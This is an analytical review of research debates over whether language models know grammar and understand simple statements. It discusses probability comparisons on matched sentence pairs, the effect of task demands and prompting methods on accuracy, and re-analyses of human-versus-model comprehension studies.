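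One example is GPT-2's preference for "The moon emerge" over "The moons emerge". The numbers below are invented, with a fixed penalty of 5 units for each error.

| Sentence | Message | Slip | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| The moon emerge (ungrammatical) | −20 | −5 | −25 |
| The moons emerge | −27 | 0 | −27 |

This imaginary model penalizes every grammatical error, but no threshold can accept the first and third sentences and reject the second. Comparing the first two sentences does reveal the penalty.

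The example also shows that two sentences can differ by only one letter and still make a bad pair. "The moon emerge" is one letter away from "The moons emerge", but most readers would take it for a slip in "The moon emerges". The two sentences therefore differ in their intended message as well as in grammaticality, because one is about a single moon and the other is about several.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect thresholds to fail. The probabilities of all possible sentences can't add up to more than 1, and there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. If a model gives an ungrammatical sentence any probability above zero, all but a finite number of the grammatical ones must be less probable than that sentence.

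### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions of this theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

The first was that the two sentences in a pair should have similar probabilities, because they share a message. The probabilities were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. This supports the claim that the message matters, but it isn't evidence that models know grammar, because a model that ignored grammar would also give similar probabilities to nearly identical sentences.

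The second prediction was that the difference in probability within a pair should track the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences, and it did in both languages. The theory also implies that this link should weaken when the pairs are less closely matched. It did in the English data but not in the Chinese data. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs, which varied less in how well they were matched, so the lack of a decline is only weak evidence against the theory.

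The third prediction was that probability would poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were unpaired. The researchers measured separation by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which would be 50% for a useless score. They tried raw probability and four versions that corrected for length or word frequency, and none exceeded 75%. If the scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences followed bell curves of equal width, 75% would mean that the best threshold was right about 68% of the time. The same models were right on about 80% of the matched pairs.

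Both sides of the dispute expected this overlap, so it doesn't favor either. The theory explains why a model could know the grammar and still show the overlap. Judging whether a model does know the grammar still requires looking at its results on matched pairs and checking whether a shortcut could have produced them.

Hu and colleagues' theory allows the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to overlap, though they admit this seems odd, since models almost always write grammatical sentences. An ungrammatical version of a common message can be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare message, even if the model rarely makes grammatical errors when expressing either.

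### Task demands

The 2023 test asked the model about single sentences, while the reply to it compared the probabilities of paired sentences, so the two differed in both the method and the use of pairs. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) used pairs with both methods. They either compared the probabilities of the two sentences or showed the model both and asked which was "more grammatically correct", with 1 or 2 as the answer. They asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences, so that a preference for one number would not improve the model's score.

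Psychologists use the term "task demands" for the abilities a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. The idea comes from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. For a language model asked whether a sentence is grammatical, task demands include understanding the question and giving the answer in the right form.

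Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 650 pairs from BLiMP and on the pairs built from the 2023 sentences. Accuracy was generally higher when they compared probabilities than when they asked the models about the sentences. Since both methods used pairs, the difference must come from asking. The difference also tended to be smaller in larger models, as expected if larger models handle task demands better.

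The trend did not hold in the Pythia and OLMo families, where the difference hardly changed with size and no model did noticeably better than guessing when asked whether a sentence was grammatical. None of the 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so their failures are weak evidence about chatbots, which have had that training.

Leivada and colleagues reject the question of which sentence is "more" grammatical, because in their view a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. Their objection to the wording is fair, but it is unlikely to explain the results, since a model that knew which of the two sentences broke a rule could still have answered.

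### Better ways of asking

A better method of asking can reveal more than sentence probabilities do. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues) compared nine methods on BLiMP and a similar Chinese benchmark. The table gives BLiMP accuracy for four of the methods. "Instruct" marks versions trained to follow instructions.

| | Sentence probability | Same, after a statement that the sentence is acceptable | Choosing A or B | Probability of "Yes" |
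|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 79.6% | 84.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 77.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral | 82.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 82.3% | 83.5% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2 | 80.4% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 86.8% |

The last column compares the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences, as White and Arase did for *FreqBLiMP*. This removes the effect of a constant bias. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for the good sentence and 85% for the bad one. It would answer "Yes" to both and be wrong about the bad one, but the comparison would still give the correct result.

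This method was the best of the nine for five of the six models. After Llama-3 was trained to follow instructions, its score on this method rose by 15 points, while its score by sentence probability fell slightly. Most likely, it became better at answering the question without learning more grammar. Qwen2 did well on the question even without such training, so the effect varies between models.

In Chinese, the "Yes" method usually did worse than plain sentence probability, and adding a statement that the sentence is acceptable worked best for every model. In English, the "Yes" method was better than the added statement on subject-verb agreement for most models, but worse on quantifiers. A low score from one method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

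The best result, 90.2%, came from letting several versions of both methods vote. Ide and colleagues report that this is 1.6 points above the human score of 88.6%, which they describe as a majority vote. But that score is for individual raters. The human majority vote reached 96.4%, which is 6.2 points above the best model result.

Models did worse under both methods on paradigms where the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" They averaged 71.6% on these paradigms and 87.9% on the others, while people averaged 83.1% and 89.7%. Because the weakness appeared under both, it probably reflects the models' knowledge and not just the demands of one task.

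### A parallel dispute about comprehension

The same disagreement arose over whether models understand simple statements. In a 2024 study, Dentella, Günther and three co-authors reported that people answered about 90% of questions about short texts correctly and that the tested models did worse. In one item, the reader learns that "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary" and must say whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no.

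Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, argue that the study overestimated people and underestimated models. They gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the text and the question together and got 85.2% right. The other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared, and got 73.0% right. GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-180B beat the second group but not the first. Two models that reason before answering, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat both groups.

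Rakshit and colleagues say that 85.2% is lower than the original 90% partly because the earlier figure included some very easy questions meant to check attention. But these made up only 5% of the total, so even if everyone got them right, they would raise 85.2% by less than a point.

The version without rereading is closer to listening to speech, and the researchers consider it the better test of natural comprehension. But the models had access to the whole text while they answered, so only the people had to rely on memory. The 85.2% seems the fairer baseline for comparing how well people and models answer such questions, and against it the original result holds for the models tested in 2024.

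The items are a more serious problem. Two fifths of them involve actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. Someone who reasonably assumes that Alice kissed Mary back gets the item wrong. Such items lowered the scores of people and of the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini. Some of the answers scored as poor comprehension are therefore sensible inferences.

Rakshit and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Llama 2 70B gave to "Yes" and "No", and the right answer was more probable on every item. A model with such probabilities should normally answer correctly when asked for one word, so Llama 2 70B's lower score in the original study probably reflects how that study prompted it or sampled its answers.

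Finally, they had 350 people review the original coding of 840 longer answers from the models. A coding was overturned only if at least 80% of an answer's reviewers disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong. One answer originally marked wrong was that the text doesn't specify whether Molly hugged John. The answer key had "no".

The changes in the models' favour suggest that the original coding was too strict, but the review is imprecise. Some answers had only five reviewers, and if all five had guessed, at least four would have disagreed with the original coding 19% of the time. Reviewers who tended to accept answers would also have produced more changes in the models' favour, just as a bias towards "yes" distorted the models' own scores in 2023.

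Rakshit and colleagues also asked people to rate seven sentences from the grammaticality debate, and the average ratings contradicted the linguists' labels for six of them. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.60, which could easily be chance with seven sentences. When prompted to answer as an expert in generative syntax, the school Chomsky founded, GPT-4o agreed with the linguists' labels on five of the seven. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance whether to treat linguists' judgments or those of most speakers as correct.

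### What each side accepts

Hu and colleagues accept part of the 2023 result, because in their own data the two older models also performed near chance when asked. They also agree that probability and grammaticality are different. Leivada and colleagues accept that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 do better when asked, though they point out that the test sentences were online by then and may have been in the training data. They say the 2023 paper made only a narrow claim about judgements, which good results from probabilities wouldn't contradict. But that paper also concluded that the models weren't sensitive to the violations, and the results on matched pairs are strong evidence against this.

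The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as knowing a grammar. Leivada and colleagues consider the ability to reject a single bad sentence central, so they don't count a model that lacks it as human-like. Hu and colleagues consider it a separate skill, because a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could have learned the structure of English perfectly and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. This seems right about the grammar itself, but it doesn't justify calling the older models' judgements human-like, because people could do both tasks.

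GPT-5.4 did well on PoSH-Bench when asked which of two sentences was grammatical, but it could compare the two. A better test would ask about newly written sentences one at a time and report d′ and the share of "yes" answers along with accuracy. Giving people the same sentences both singly and in pairs would show how much comparison helps them.
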